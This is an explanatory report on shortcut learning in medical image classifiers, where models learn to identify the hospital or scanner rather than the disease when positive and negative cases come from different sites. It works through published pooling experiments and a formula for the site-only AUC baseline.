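# Shortcut learning from hospital and scanner differences when positive and negative cases come from different sites

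## What a shortcut is, and how medical classifiers are trained and scored

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers during development by relying on a cue its developers did not intend it to use, then gets answers wrong when that cue is absent. In medical imaging, the cue is often the hospital an image came from, because scanners, settings and processing software differ between hospitals and change how the images look. If the sick patients in a data set came from one hospital and the healthy ones from another, a model can separate the two groups by identifying the hospital and score very well without learning anything about the disease.

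Two scanners are enough to create a shortcut. Suppose every diseased patient was scanned on a machine from manufacturer A and every healthy patient on one from manufacturer B, and the two makes produce images of different average brightness. Kooi (2022), in *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, explains that if the makes are far easier to tell apart than the signs of disease, the model learns to identify the make and can classify the training data perfectly. Suppose the model is then tested on 100 new diseased patients and 100 new healthy ones, with half of each group scanned on A and half on B. The rule "A means diseased" is right about the 50 diseased patients from A and the 50 healthy patients from B, and wrong about the other 100. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, the same as random guessing.

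### From labelled images to a score

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes an image and outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, which users read as an estimated probability of disease. Developers start with a set of images, each labelled with a diagnosis from a biopsy, a laboratory test or a radiologist's reading. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, write X for the image and Y for the label, so training amounts to estimating P(Y|X), the probability of the label given the image. The training software runs images through the function, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, repeating this many thousands of times. Nothing in this process specifies which property of the image the score should depend on.

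Developers divide the labelled cases into three parts. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, and the validation set to monitor progress, compare versions and decide when to stop. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on unseen cases. Kooi describes the work as a loop in which developers train the model, check it on the validation set, change the data or the model, and repeat until the result is good enough to test. But Castro and colleagues warn that developers reuse the same data over many rounds, so information leaks from the test set into training and the reported performance becomes unrealistic.

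"Validation" is ambiguous because machine-learning researchers use it for tuning and medical researchers use it for the final check. Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to write "internal testing" and "external testing" instead. An internal test uses unseen cases from the institutions that supplied the training data, while an external test uses cases from other institutions.

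Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Sensitivity (machine-learning papers call it recall) is the share of diseased cases that score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that score below it. Five patients will do for an example:

| Patient | True state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | diseased | 0.9 |
| 2 | diseased | 0.7 |
| 3 | healthy | 0.6 |
| 4 | diseased | 0.4 |
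| 5 | healthy | 0.2 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier correctly labels two of the three diseased patients (sensitivity 67%) and one of the two healthy ones (specificity 50%). Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100% and leaves specificity at 50%.

Because these figures change with the threshold, most studies also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes the AUC as the probability that a randomly drawn diseased case scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy case. The diseased patient has the higher score in five of the table's six pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient; the exception is patient 4 against patient 3. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives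 1. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so patient 1's score of 0.9 counts the same whether it came from a tumour or from a brighter detector.

### The site as a confounder

In this report, "site" or "source" means the institution, scanner group or data set that a case came from, including its equipment, its processing and the people it recruited. The site signature is whatever in the input allows a model to identify the site.

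A confounder is a variable associated with both the input and the label, which creates a link between them that does not come from the disease. Kooi gives the example of two hospitals, one using only Siemens CT scanners and the other only Philips. Smoking is more common near the first, so lung nodules associated with smoking are also more common there. If a model does worse on the first hospital's scans, the cause may be the nodules, the scanner or both, and an overall comparison of the two hospitals cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, rank confounding effects among the most critical obstacles to using deep learning for discovery in medical imaging.

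A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows how the site gets in:

```
             site
            /    \
           v      v
       image <--- label (disease)
```

The arrow from label to image, the one developers care about, means that disease changes the anatomy, which changes the image. Castro and colleagues call such a task "anticausal" because the model has to work back from effect to cause. The arrow from site to image stands for equipment and processing. The arrow from site to label mostly stands for how the data were assembled, since hospitals do not usually cause the disease in question. Castro and colleagues treat this as a form of selection bias and give curated benchmark collections as one example. When the choice of cases depends on both the label and something that affects the image, the chosen cases show an association that the wider population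 lacks.

When the site is linked to both the image and the label, a classifier can predict the label from signs of the disease or signs of the site. How well the site predicts the label depends on how the data are pooled. In a complete label split, every positive case comes from one set of sites and every negative case from another, as in the two-scanner example. In a partial label split, each site contributes both classes but in different proportions. Some formal treatments leave out the complete split, which is the extreme case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) criticizes an earlier definition of spurious correlation (an association in the data that does not reflect the task itself) for this omission, since such correlations can have a coefficient of exactly one.

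### Shortcuts, overfitting and domain shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names in use for one phenomenon. It helps to distinguish the confounder, which is the variable (here the site), from the shortcut, which is the rule that a model builds on it.

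Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate the idea by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the positions changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks it as the right choice, and a test on more pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish the three rules either. The two-scanner data set has the same defect, because "manufacturer A" and "diseased" pick out the same patients in the training set and in any test set drawn from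 the same pool.

Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, deliberately built a complete label split from real scans. All positive images were tumour slices from a Duke University collection, and all negatives came from fastMRI, a separate public collection. They trained two networks of different design and tested both on MAMA-MIA, a third collection from several clinical centres. Accuracy was 0.505 for one network and 0.527 for the other, with sensitivity above 0.99 in both. Together with the reported precision, these figures imply specificities of about 1% and 6%, so both networks labelled nearly every slice a tumour. They then retrained the same networks on data in which each source supplied both classes. Accuracy rose to 0.846 and 0.888, and the implied specificity to 73% and 78%.

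That effect is large, but the comparison does not fully isolate the label split. The mixed training set was bigger and also included tumour-free slices from women with breast cancer. The negatives in MAMA-MIA are the same kind of slice, so part of the gain may come from better-matched negatives.

Shortcut learning is different from overfitting, though people often confuse the two. An overfitted model has learned accidental features of its training cases, including noise. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, stress that a shortcut is instead a real regularity in the data, though a superficial and misleading one. Geirhos and colleagues define overfitting by failure on held-out cases from the same distribution, so an ordinary internal test exposes it. A model that relies on a site shortcut passes that test, because the held-out cases carry the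 same site signatures attached to the same labels.

Domain shift is hard to tell from a shortcut because both can lower a model's performance at a new hospital. In plain domain shift, the model has learned signs of the disease, but the new inputs look different enough to make those signs harder to detect. Castro and colleagues call the scanner version "acquisition shift", in which the anatomy is the same but the scanner records it differently. In one comparison in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), kidney CT models averaged an AUC of 0.819 on scans from the manufacturer group they were trained on and 0.763 on scans from outside that group. The 0.056 drop is about as large as the spread reported around each average, and the models still performed far better than chance.

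Even a shift of this kind can do harm if an average hides it. Kooi imagines a model that detects every diseased case on manufacturer A's scanners and half of them on manufacturer B's. On a test set with 90% of its scans from A, sensitivity is 95%. A clinic with the opposite mix would get 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55% (the tutorial mistakenly prints 54%). The model has not learned a false association, and more training cases from B might well fix the problem.

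Shortcuts need a different fix from domain adaptation, a family of methods that adjust a model to a new hospital's images. These methods rely on the model having learned patterns at the old hospital that are worth carrying over. Lin and colleagues point out that a model with a shortcut may never have learned the underlying patterns, which would leave little to carry over.

### Why data sets divide by label

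A label split tends to result from where patients and archives are located, and few developers would choose one. People with serious or rare conditions go to specialist centres, and Lin and colleagues note that a cancer hospital may hold a larger share of diseased cases than a community hospital. Healthy people have little reason to visit specialist centres, so the controls come from elsewhere.

Diseased and healthy cell samples can also come from different laboratories. *It's easy to fool yourself* (2019) describes a classifier trained to distinguish cells of people with spinal muscular atrophy, a rare inherited disease, from those of healthy people. In each round, the researchers held out the cells of one diseased and one healthy person and tested the model on them. The model beat chance in every round except the only one in which both cell lines came from the same laboratory. One round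 is weak evidence, and the paper notes that those two lines may have been outliers, but a laboratory shortcut would produce this pattern.

Existing archives add to the problem because they were built for other purposes. The Duke collection holds 922 patients, all with biopsy-confirmed invasive breast cancer. fastMRI was built to provide raw data for research on faster image reconstruction, and the breast subset that Dadrast and Usefi used has 51 patients without a lesion, 159 with benign findings and 90 with cancer. Anyone who needs many women with cancer and some without can easily download both archives and take all the positive cases from Duke and all the negative cases from fastMRI, so that the source of each scan matches its label. Composite COVID-19 X-ray collections came about in much the same way, and *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging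 Datasets* (2020) called them "completely confounded" with the diagnosis.

Breast screening data contain few positive cases because the disease is rare, which gives developers a reason to add cases from other sources. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) used 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, fewer than 3% of them suspicious. Two public mammography collections, CBIS-DDSM and CMMD, offer thousands of images with biopsy-confirmed findings but no normal screening exams, so a developer who adds images from them to the screening data adds only abnormal cases. Some positives still come from the screening programme, but every image in the combined data with the signature of CBIS-DDSM or CMMD has a positive label.

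## How pooling hospitals makes the source predict the diagnosis

Pooling patients from several hospitals introduces differences in disease rate between hospitals, which no single hospital's data contain. A model that can tell which hospital an image came from can rank patients by that hospital's disease rate. Developers can calculate the score from this ranking alone before training, because it depends on a few patient counts.

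### The score available from the hospital alone

Take two hospitals, A and B, with the disease more common at A. Imagine a rule that ignores the image and ranks every patient from A above every patient from B. It cannot order two patients from the same hospital, so it gives them equal scores. Write a for P(site A | positive), the share of diseased patients who come from A, and b for P(site A | negative), the share of healthy patients who come from A. A random pair of one diseased and one healthy patient has three possible outcomes, and the AUC counts a tie as half:

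| Where the pair comes from | Probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patient from A, healthy patient from B | a(1 − b) | 1 |
| Diseased patient from B, healthy patient from A | (1 − a)b | 0 |
| Both from the same hospital | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) | ½ |

Multiplying each probability by its credit and adding up gives the site-only baseline:

```
AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]
    = ½(1 + a − b)
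    = ½(1 + P(site A | positive) − P(site A | negative))
```

When both hospitals have the same disease rate, a equals b, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the hospitals' sizes. When the labels are completely split between the hospitals, a is 1 and b is 0, so the AUC is 1. The expression also gives the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of the rule "A means diseased", because that rule has sensitivity a and specificity 1 − b. With more than two hospitals, the baseline comes from ranking the hospitals by disease rate and counting pairs in the same way.

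Suppose each hospital supplies 1,000 patients, and the disease rate is 30% at A and 10% at B. Then A has 300 of the 400 diseased patients (a = 0.75) and 700 of the 1,600 healthy ones (b = 0.44), and the baseline is 0.66. If B had no diseased patients, a would rise to 1, but A would still have 700 of the 1,700 healthy patients, and the baseline would be 0.79. So even when every positive case comes from one hospital, the shortcut is imperfect if that hospital also supplies healthy patients.

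Adding positive-only collections to screening data, as in the mammography example above, removes that protection. No healthy patient comes from the added collections, so b is 0. If those collections supply 90% of the positive cases, the baseline is 0.95.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues measured the effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center (112,120 images), Mount Sinai Hospital (42,396) and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care (3,807). The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

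Differences in sickness explain only part of that gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. But the sites also used different labelling rules, which link the hospital to the label just as effectively as differences in disease do. At Mount Sinai, the software that extracted labels from radiologists' reports marked an image as positive if the radiologist raised pneumonia as a possibility, which is more liberal than the practice at the other two sites.

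The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. For these two hospitals, they kept all of a patient's images in the same split (training, tuning or test). They used Indiana images only for external testing. The table gives the AUC at each hospital.

| Training images | Tested at the NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
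| NIH only | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

On a test set that pooled images from both training hospitals, the jointly trained network reached an AUC of 0.931. Ranking the same images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, a calculation Zech and colleagues added after outside reviewers had seen their analysis. The formula gives nearly the same baseline, 0.857, for the full data, where Mount Sinai has 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images (a = 0.915) and 27,881 of the 138,648 others (b = 0.201).

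The joint network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, well below its pooled score of 0.931 and about the same as the networks trained at each hospital alone. Pooling hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within a hospital, so the high pooled score came from pairs of patients at different hospitals. The images contained enough information to rank those pairs by hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

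The joint network had the highest score of the three at Indiana, so its drop from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana doesn't prove that pooling made the network worse there. The ranking of the three networks could be chance, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the uncertainty is large (the 95% confidence interval for 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885). The study does establish that the pooled test greatly overstated how well the network would rank patients at a new hospital.

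A single hospital also pools images from different departments. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from the inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and a network identified the department correctly for every test image. But the emergency department supplied only 2,235 of the 31,076 images, and the formula gives a baseline of about 0.51. Recognizing the source is therefore a useful shortcut only if the positive cases are also split between sources differently from the negative ones.

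High baselines also occur outside imaging. *Machine learning enables detection of early-stage colorectal cancer by whole-genome sequencing*, from 2019, used DNA fragments in blood to detect cancer. It reported that a model given only the name of the institution that supplied each sample reached an AUC of 0.87 in ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest. The AUC was 0.51 in a version of the test that controlled for the institution.

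### Five cohorts with different disease rates

The three hospital systems differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of the rates, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts from the same two training hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The baselines in the table are calculated from the formula; the other figures are the study's results.

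| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Site-only baseline (arithmetic) | Internal AUC, both hospitals pooled | External AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the first row, Mount Sinai has 990 of the 1,000 patients with pneumonia (a = 0.99) and 9,010 of the 19,000 without it (b = 0.474), so the baseline is 0.76. The baseline could not be much higher in this design, because each hospital always supplies about half of the patients without pneumonia.

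When the hospitals have equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores agree. As the rates move apart, the internal score rises and the external score falls, whichever hospital has the higher rate. A developer who chose among these cohorts by internal score would pick the one whose network performs worst at Indiana.

The experiment clearly shows that unequal rates inflate the internal score. All four unequal cohorts had significantly higher internal scores than the balanced one, and all four networks did significantly better internally than in Indiana. Unequal rates probably also make the network worse at detecting pneumonia elsewhere, since the results are consistently in that direction. This is less certain because the external scores have intervals of roughly 0.09 on either side, and they overlap.

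The first and last rows have the same baseline, but their internal scores differ by 0.05. One likely reason is that pneumonia was easier to rank at Mount Sinai, where the single-hospital network scored 0.802, compared with 0.750 at the NIH. When nearly all the pneumonia patients come from Mount Sinai, comparisons within that hospital have more weight in the internal score.

### Why a complete split is different

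As positive and negative cases become more unevenly divided between sites, a baseline that predicts the diagnosis from the site alone improves smoothly. But what a model can learn from the data changes abruptly when the split becomes complete, because no site then has both positive and negative cases to compare.

Consider two rules, "recognise the site" and "recognise the disease". In the first cohort of the table above, the rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia" is wrong about 9,010 healthy patients at Mount Sinai and 10 ill ones at the NIH. Training penalises wrong answers, so a network that relied only on the hospital could reduce its penalty by also learning signs of pneumonia. Under a complete split, no such patients exist. For every case i, with image xᵢ and label yᵢ:

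```
site rule(xᵢ) = disease rule(xᵢ) = yᵢ
```

Training adds up a penalty for each case that depends only on the model's answer and the label. The two rules give the same answer on every case, so they receive the same total. They also get the same accuracy, AUC and any other score on held-out cases from the same pool. Collecting more cases in the same way would not help, because the rules would agree on those too. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well however much data there is.

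A single measurement shows the same problem. Suppose the positive images are, on average, 10 units brighter than the negative ones, and that disease and site simply add their effects:

```
10 = effect of disease + effect of site
```

When all positive cases come from one hospital and all negative cases from another, the data give only the sum of the disease effect and the site effect. If that sum is 10, the disease could account for all of it, the site could account for all of it, or the disease could contribute 4 and the site 6. Under a partial split, at least one hospital has both diseased and healthy patients, and comparing them gives an estimate of the disease effect with the site held fixed. Under a complete split, no hospital has both, so neither this comparison nor a within-site AUC can be computed.

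Gene-expression researchers describe the same problem with laboratory batches. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* gives the example of researchers who combine data from their own cancer patients with a public data set of healthy volunteers. According to the paper, statistical removal of batch effects should work best when batch and diagnosis are only weakly linked, because only then can researchers separate the two effects.

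Only evidence from outside the split data can separate the rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a training method for "complete correlation" that uses unlabelled cases from a new setting where the association is weaker. The method trains a small set of models that fit the original data in different ways, then uses the new cases to choose among them. According to the paper, methods built for milder correlations are likely to fail here. A validation set with the same split can't help choose among the models either. In *SpurBreast* (2025), a breast MRI dataset for studying such failures, the training and validation sets have the same link between the label and an image property by design, while a separate test set does not.

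A model trained on split data may have learned to recognise the disease, the source, or a mixture of both, and its internal scores would look the same in each case. The breast MRI networks described earlier did badly on an outside test, classifying nearly every slice in a third collection as a tumour.

In some recent benchmarks, positive and negative cases still come from entirely separate sources. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain MRI scans in which the images without a tumour come from one source and those with a tumour from others. A classifier trained on file-header information, which contains no anatomy, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. A network could therefore score just as well on this benchmark without learning to detect tumours.

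A nearly complete split between positive and negative cases causes almost the same problem, and the source can be a time period instead of a hospital. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) includes a set of thermal breast images with dates in their file names. In the test data, every image from 2012 is normal and every image from 2015 onwards is from a sick patient. Predicting the diagnosis from the year alone gave an AUC of 0.974, while the networks scored between 0.934 and 0.990. Only two years contained both classes, with 14 normal and 7 sick images in total, and within those years the year alone still gave an AUC of 0.821. The researchers concluded that they could not separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the time period.

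### Adding a second hospital to the training data

Most pooled data sets have partial splits, where a second hospital adds cases and a wider range of equipment and patients but can also introduce a shortcut. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested which effect is larger.

They used four public chest X-ray collections and nine labels, including pneumonia, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then tested both networks on unseen images from the two collections. Four starting collections, three possible additions to each and nine labels make 108 settings. They trained each configuration three times.

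The comparison gives pooling an advantage, because the added training images come from one of the hospitals in the test. The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is the network's accuracy in whichever group it does worst on. There are four groups, one for each combination of hospital and class, such as diseased patients from the first hospital. Unlike an overall average, worst-group accuracy is always low when the network gets nearly every case in one group wrong.

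Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers removed images at random so that the combined set was no larger than the original, the share rose to 51%. Some of the benefit of pooling therefore came from having more images.

To test whether the networks were using the hospital, Compton and colleagues split the test cases by whether the hospital alone would predict the diagnosis correctly. If hospital A has the higher disease rate, the rule "A means diseased" is right about A's diseased patients and B's healthy ones, which the paper calls the shortcut group. It is wrong about A's healthy patients and B's diseased ones, the leftover group. A network that starts to use the hospital should improve on the shortcut group and get worse on the leftover group, whereas one that gets better at recognizing the disease should not get worse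 on either. In 37 of the 47 settings with a decline, accuracy rose in the shortcut group and fell in the leftover group. In 44 of the 47, the worst result among the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis was for one in the leftover group.

This is good evidence for a shortcut, though part of the decline may simply come from a lower disease rate in the training data. Adding a hospital with little disease lowers that rate, and a network trained at a lower rate tends to predict disease less often. Accuracy then falls among diseased patients at both hospitals, even if the network does not use the hospital as a cue. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to this effect, and it was already low, with a median of 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. But the effect does not easily explain the pattern in the 37 settings, because predicting disease less often would also raise accuracy among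 healthy patients at both hospitals, including those in the leftover group.

The harm depended on which collection the researchers added. The last two columns below give the share of settings in which worst-group accuracy fell after they added each collection, first unchanged and then with equalised disease rates.

| Collection added | Images | Pneumonia rate | Cardiomegaly rate | Worse after adding | Worse after adding and equalising |
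|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 243,000 | 6.82% | 17.05% | 33% | 11% |
| CheXpert | 192,000 | 2.43% | 12.38% | 37% | 30% |
| PadChest | 100,000 | 4.84% | 9.15% | 44% | 15% |
| NIH | 113,000 | 1.31% | 2.51% | 59% | 22% |

For most labels, adding a hospital did more harm the lower its disease rate was compared with the original collection. Predictions from the disease, the ratio of the two rates and their interaction had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes, which leaves a good deal unexplained. The effect also depended heavily on the disease, as adding a hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly but often hurt with pneumonia.

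The strength of the association does not explain that contrast. When MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection are pooled, the site-only baseline is about 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.64 for cardiomegaly, so the shortcut is slightly more useful for cardiomegaly, the disease that pooling helped. This fits Compton and colleagues' suggestion that an enlarged heart is easier to recognise, so a network gains less from identifying the hospital. The pneumonia result also shows that a shortcut can do damage even when its baseline is far below the 0.861 of the Mount Sinai and NIH pool.

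The researchers trained a network to identify the source of an image from only the 8 × 8 pixels at its centre, about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image. The network could tell whether the square came from the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert pair or the NIH and PadChest pair 99.6% of the time. It identified which of the four datasets the square came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

They also tested networks trained only to detect disease. They froze each network and trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) on its internal features. The probe could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals whose images the network had not been trained on. The same features identified the disease only 70% to 80% of the time. The group analysis matters because a probe can't show whether the network actually uses the hospital information to make a diagnosis.

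### What equalising the disease rates fixes

If the two hospitals have the same disease rate, the formula gives a site-only baseline of 0.5, so the hospital alone does not predict the diagnosis. Compton and colleagues equalised the rates by undersampling, removing healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates matched. They left the other hospital's data unchanged.

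In the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool 45 times, and in 33 of those 45 the balanced pool also beat training on the single hospital. In the remaining 14 settings, the developers would still have done better not to add the second hospital. In the 61 settings where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times. Over all 108 settings, the balanced pool did worse than the single hospital in about 21, compared with 47 for the unbalanced pool.

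One reason for the failures is that undersampling discards so much data. The NIH collection has about 1,480 pneumonia images among 113,000. To match MIMIC-CXR's pneumonia rate of 6.82%, it would have to shrink to about 21,700 images, losing four-fifths of its data. Compton and colleagues found that balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 27% of settings, but in 16% when they compared balanced and unbalanced pools of the same size. Lost data therefore explain some of the failures, but not all of them.

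According to earlier theory, balancing disease rates across hospitals makes the hospital and the diagnosis independent across the whole data set, but they can still be related among images that look alike. Suppose disease adds one unit of brightness and hospital A's scanner also adds one. In a balanced pool, an image with two units is from a diseased patient at A, and an image with none is from a healthy patient at B. An image with one unit could be from a healthy patient at A or a diseased patient at B, so the network can only guess. If the network is later used mostly on patients from A, one unit nearly always means healthy, and its guesses from the balanced pool are wrong. The hospital therefore still affects the network's errors, even though the disease rates in the pool were equal.

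The theory predicts this problem when the image does not reveal the hospital perfectly. If another part of the image identified the scanner with certainty, the network could correct for the extra brightness. Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), and that networks trained on that label had features that were the least predictive of the hospital (93% against 99%). This agrees with the theory, but atelectasis is only one of nine labels.

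*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) had reached a related conclusion for linear models. An irrelevant feature's relation to the label does not alone determine how much a model depends on that feature, because the other features also matter. The paper therefore warns that collecting a balanced data set is not enough.

Balancing also raises the overall disease rate, because it removes only healthy patients, so the network will tend to call more patients diseased. That alone could improve accuracy in a neglected diseased group, so some of the 45 improvements may not come from breaking the link between hospital and label. The researchers did not test giving the scarce cases more weight instead of discarding the plentiful ones. Neither method works with a complete split, because there are no scarce cases to keep or reweight.

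### Later pooling experiments

Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) tested the shortcut directly in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*. They trained networks on microscope images from several American and Australian centres to distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They first left one centre out of the training data, then added images of only one cancer type from that centre. The other centres supplied both types throughout.

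One network misclassified 14% of squamous cell images from Johns Hopkins when it was trained without any images from that hospital. After the researchers added only adenocarcinoma images from Johns Hopkins to the training data, that error rose to 71%, while the error on the hospital's adenocarcinoma images fell from 50% to 7%. The network had evidently learned to associate Johns Hopkins with adenocarcinoma, even though the training images from the other centres included both types. The researchers tested three network designs and five arrangements of centres, leaving out each cancer type in turn, and the average error on the missing type rose in all 30 comparisons.

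The experiment supports Compton and colleagues' account, and the mechanism is easier to see because only one block of images changes. But adding adenocarcinoma images also makes that cancer type more common in the training data as a whole, which could make the network predict it more often regardless of the centre. Adding the same number of adenocarcinoma images from a different centre would show how much of the rise is due to this.

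Work in pathology has also found that disease networks encode the hospital. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance for reuse in many tasks. In every model tested, images from the same medical centre substantially influenced errors in predicting the cancer type.

Results on whether pooling is harmful overall are more mixed. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five networks on photographs of the back of the eye from three public collections. They trained on one collection or a pool of two and tested on a collection left out of training. The average AUC was 0.695 with pooling and 0.702 with single collections, a difference well within the uncertainty. Pooling gave an AUC 0.034 higher than training on the worse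 of the two collections alone and 0.048 lower than training on the better one. A developer without labelled images from the new hospital does not know which collection is better, so pooling offers some protection against a bad choice.

Rahman and colleagues' results differ by pool, possibly because the site predicts the diagnosis better in some pools than in others. Applying the site-only formula to the published counts gives baselines of about 0.56 and 0.60 for the two pools that brought small gains of 0.009 and 0.008. The third pool has a baseline of 0.66 and brought a loss of 0.038. Three overlapping pools cannot establish a relationship, and the collections also differ in cropping, colour and labelling rules. Rahman and colleagues did not test the cause.

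Work on predictions from patient records also shows that hospitals can differ too much for their data to be combined freely. In experiments that used up one source before adding another, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) found that accuracy was highest when as much of the data as possible came from a single source. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) found that training on all seven hospitals in its study raised the average AUC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, but that further training on growing amounts of community-hospital data steadily lowered performance at the academic ones. Either result could occur without a shortcut, because a model can also get worse when the added patients differ from those it will serve.

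Sometimes pooling does no measurable harm. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), a model trained on intensive-care patients from two Dutch hospitals matched each hospital's own model, with AUCs of 0.709 and 0.740. At a third hospital, it scored 0.711, compared with 0.697 and 0.705 for the two single-hospital models, though its lead over the better one was only about as large as the variation between test rounds.

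## What in an image reveals the hospital it came from

A model can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. In the pooling experiments, networks did this almost without error, and 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of a chest X-ray were enough to tell two of the collections apart. Equipment, staff habits, software and patients all differ between hospitals, and each leaves traces in the image.

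### Where the site signature comes from

The most visible clues are letters on the image. Radiographers place a lead L or R next to the patient to mark the left or right side of the body, and many systems also print text onto the image. The typeface, size and position vary between hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, show one X-ray from each of the four public collections that Compton and colleagues pooled (the NIH collection is listed as ChestX-ray14), and all four X-rays have text on them. This text tends to be near the corners, so developers can crop out or cover most of it.

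Medical equipment is harder to remove from an image. Breathing tubes and chest drains appear more often in collections with many critically ill patients. A tube is therefore a clue to both the hospital and how sick the patient is, so a model can use it as a shortcut even within a single hospital.

The framing of the X-rays also differs between collections. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used software to outline the organs in X-rays from the same four collections. Background took up 40% of the average CheXpert image and 30% of the average PadChest image. Each lung covered 16% to 17% of a PadChest image, compared with 12% to 14% in the other collections. Radiographers may position patients differently, the patients may differ in build, or the publishers may have cropped the files differently, but the measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

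The scanner affects every pixel. In an X-ray, the energy and angle of the beam, the dose and the detector noise all change the image. MRI operators choose an echo time, a repetition time and a flip angle, which together determine how bright each tissue looks compared with the others. CT is more standardised, although slice thickness, pixel size and dose still vary. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* found a matching pattern when models were tested on another manufacturer's scans. The AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT, though the MRI average is only 0.034 without one prostate experiment that had a drop of 0.286. A scanner can still be easy to identify when the drop is small, because the drop only reflects how much the scanner's traces interfered with the diagnosis.

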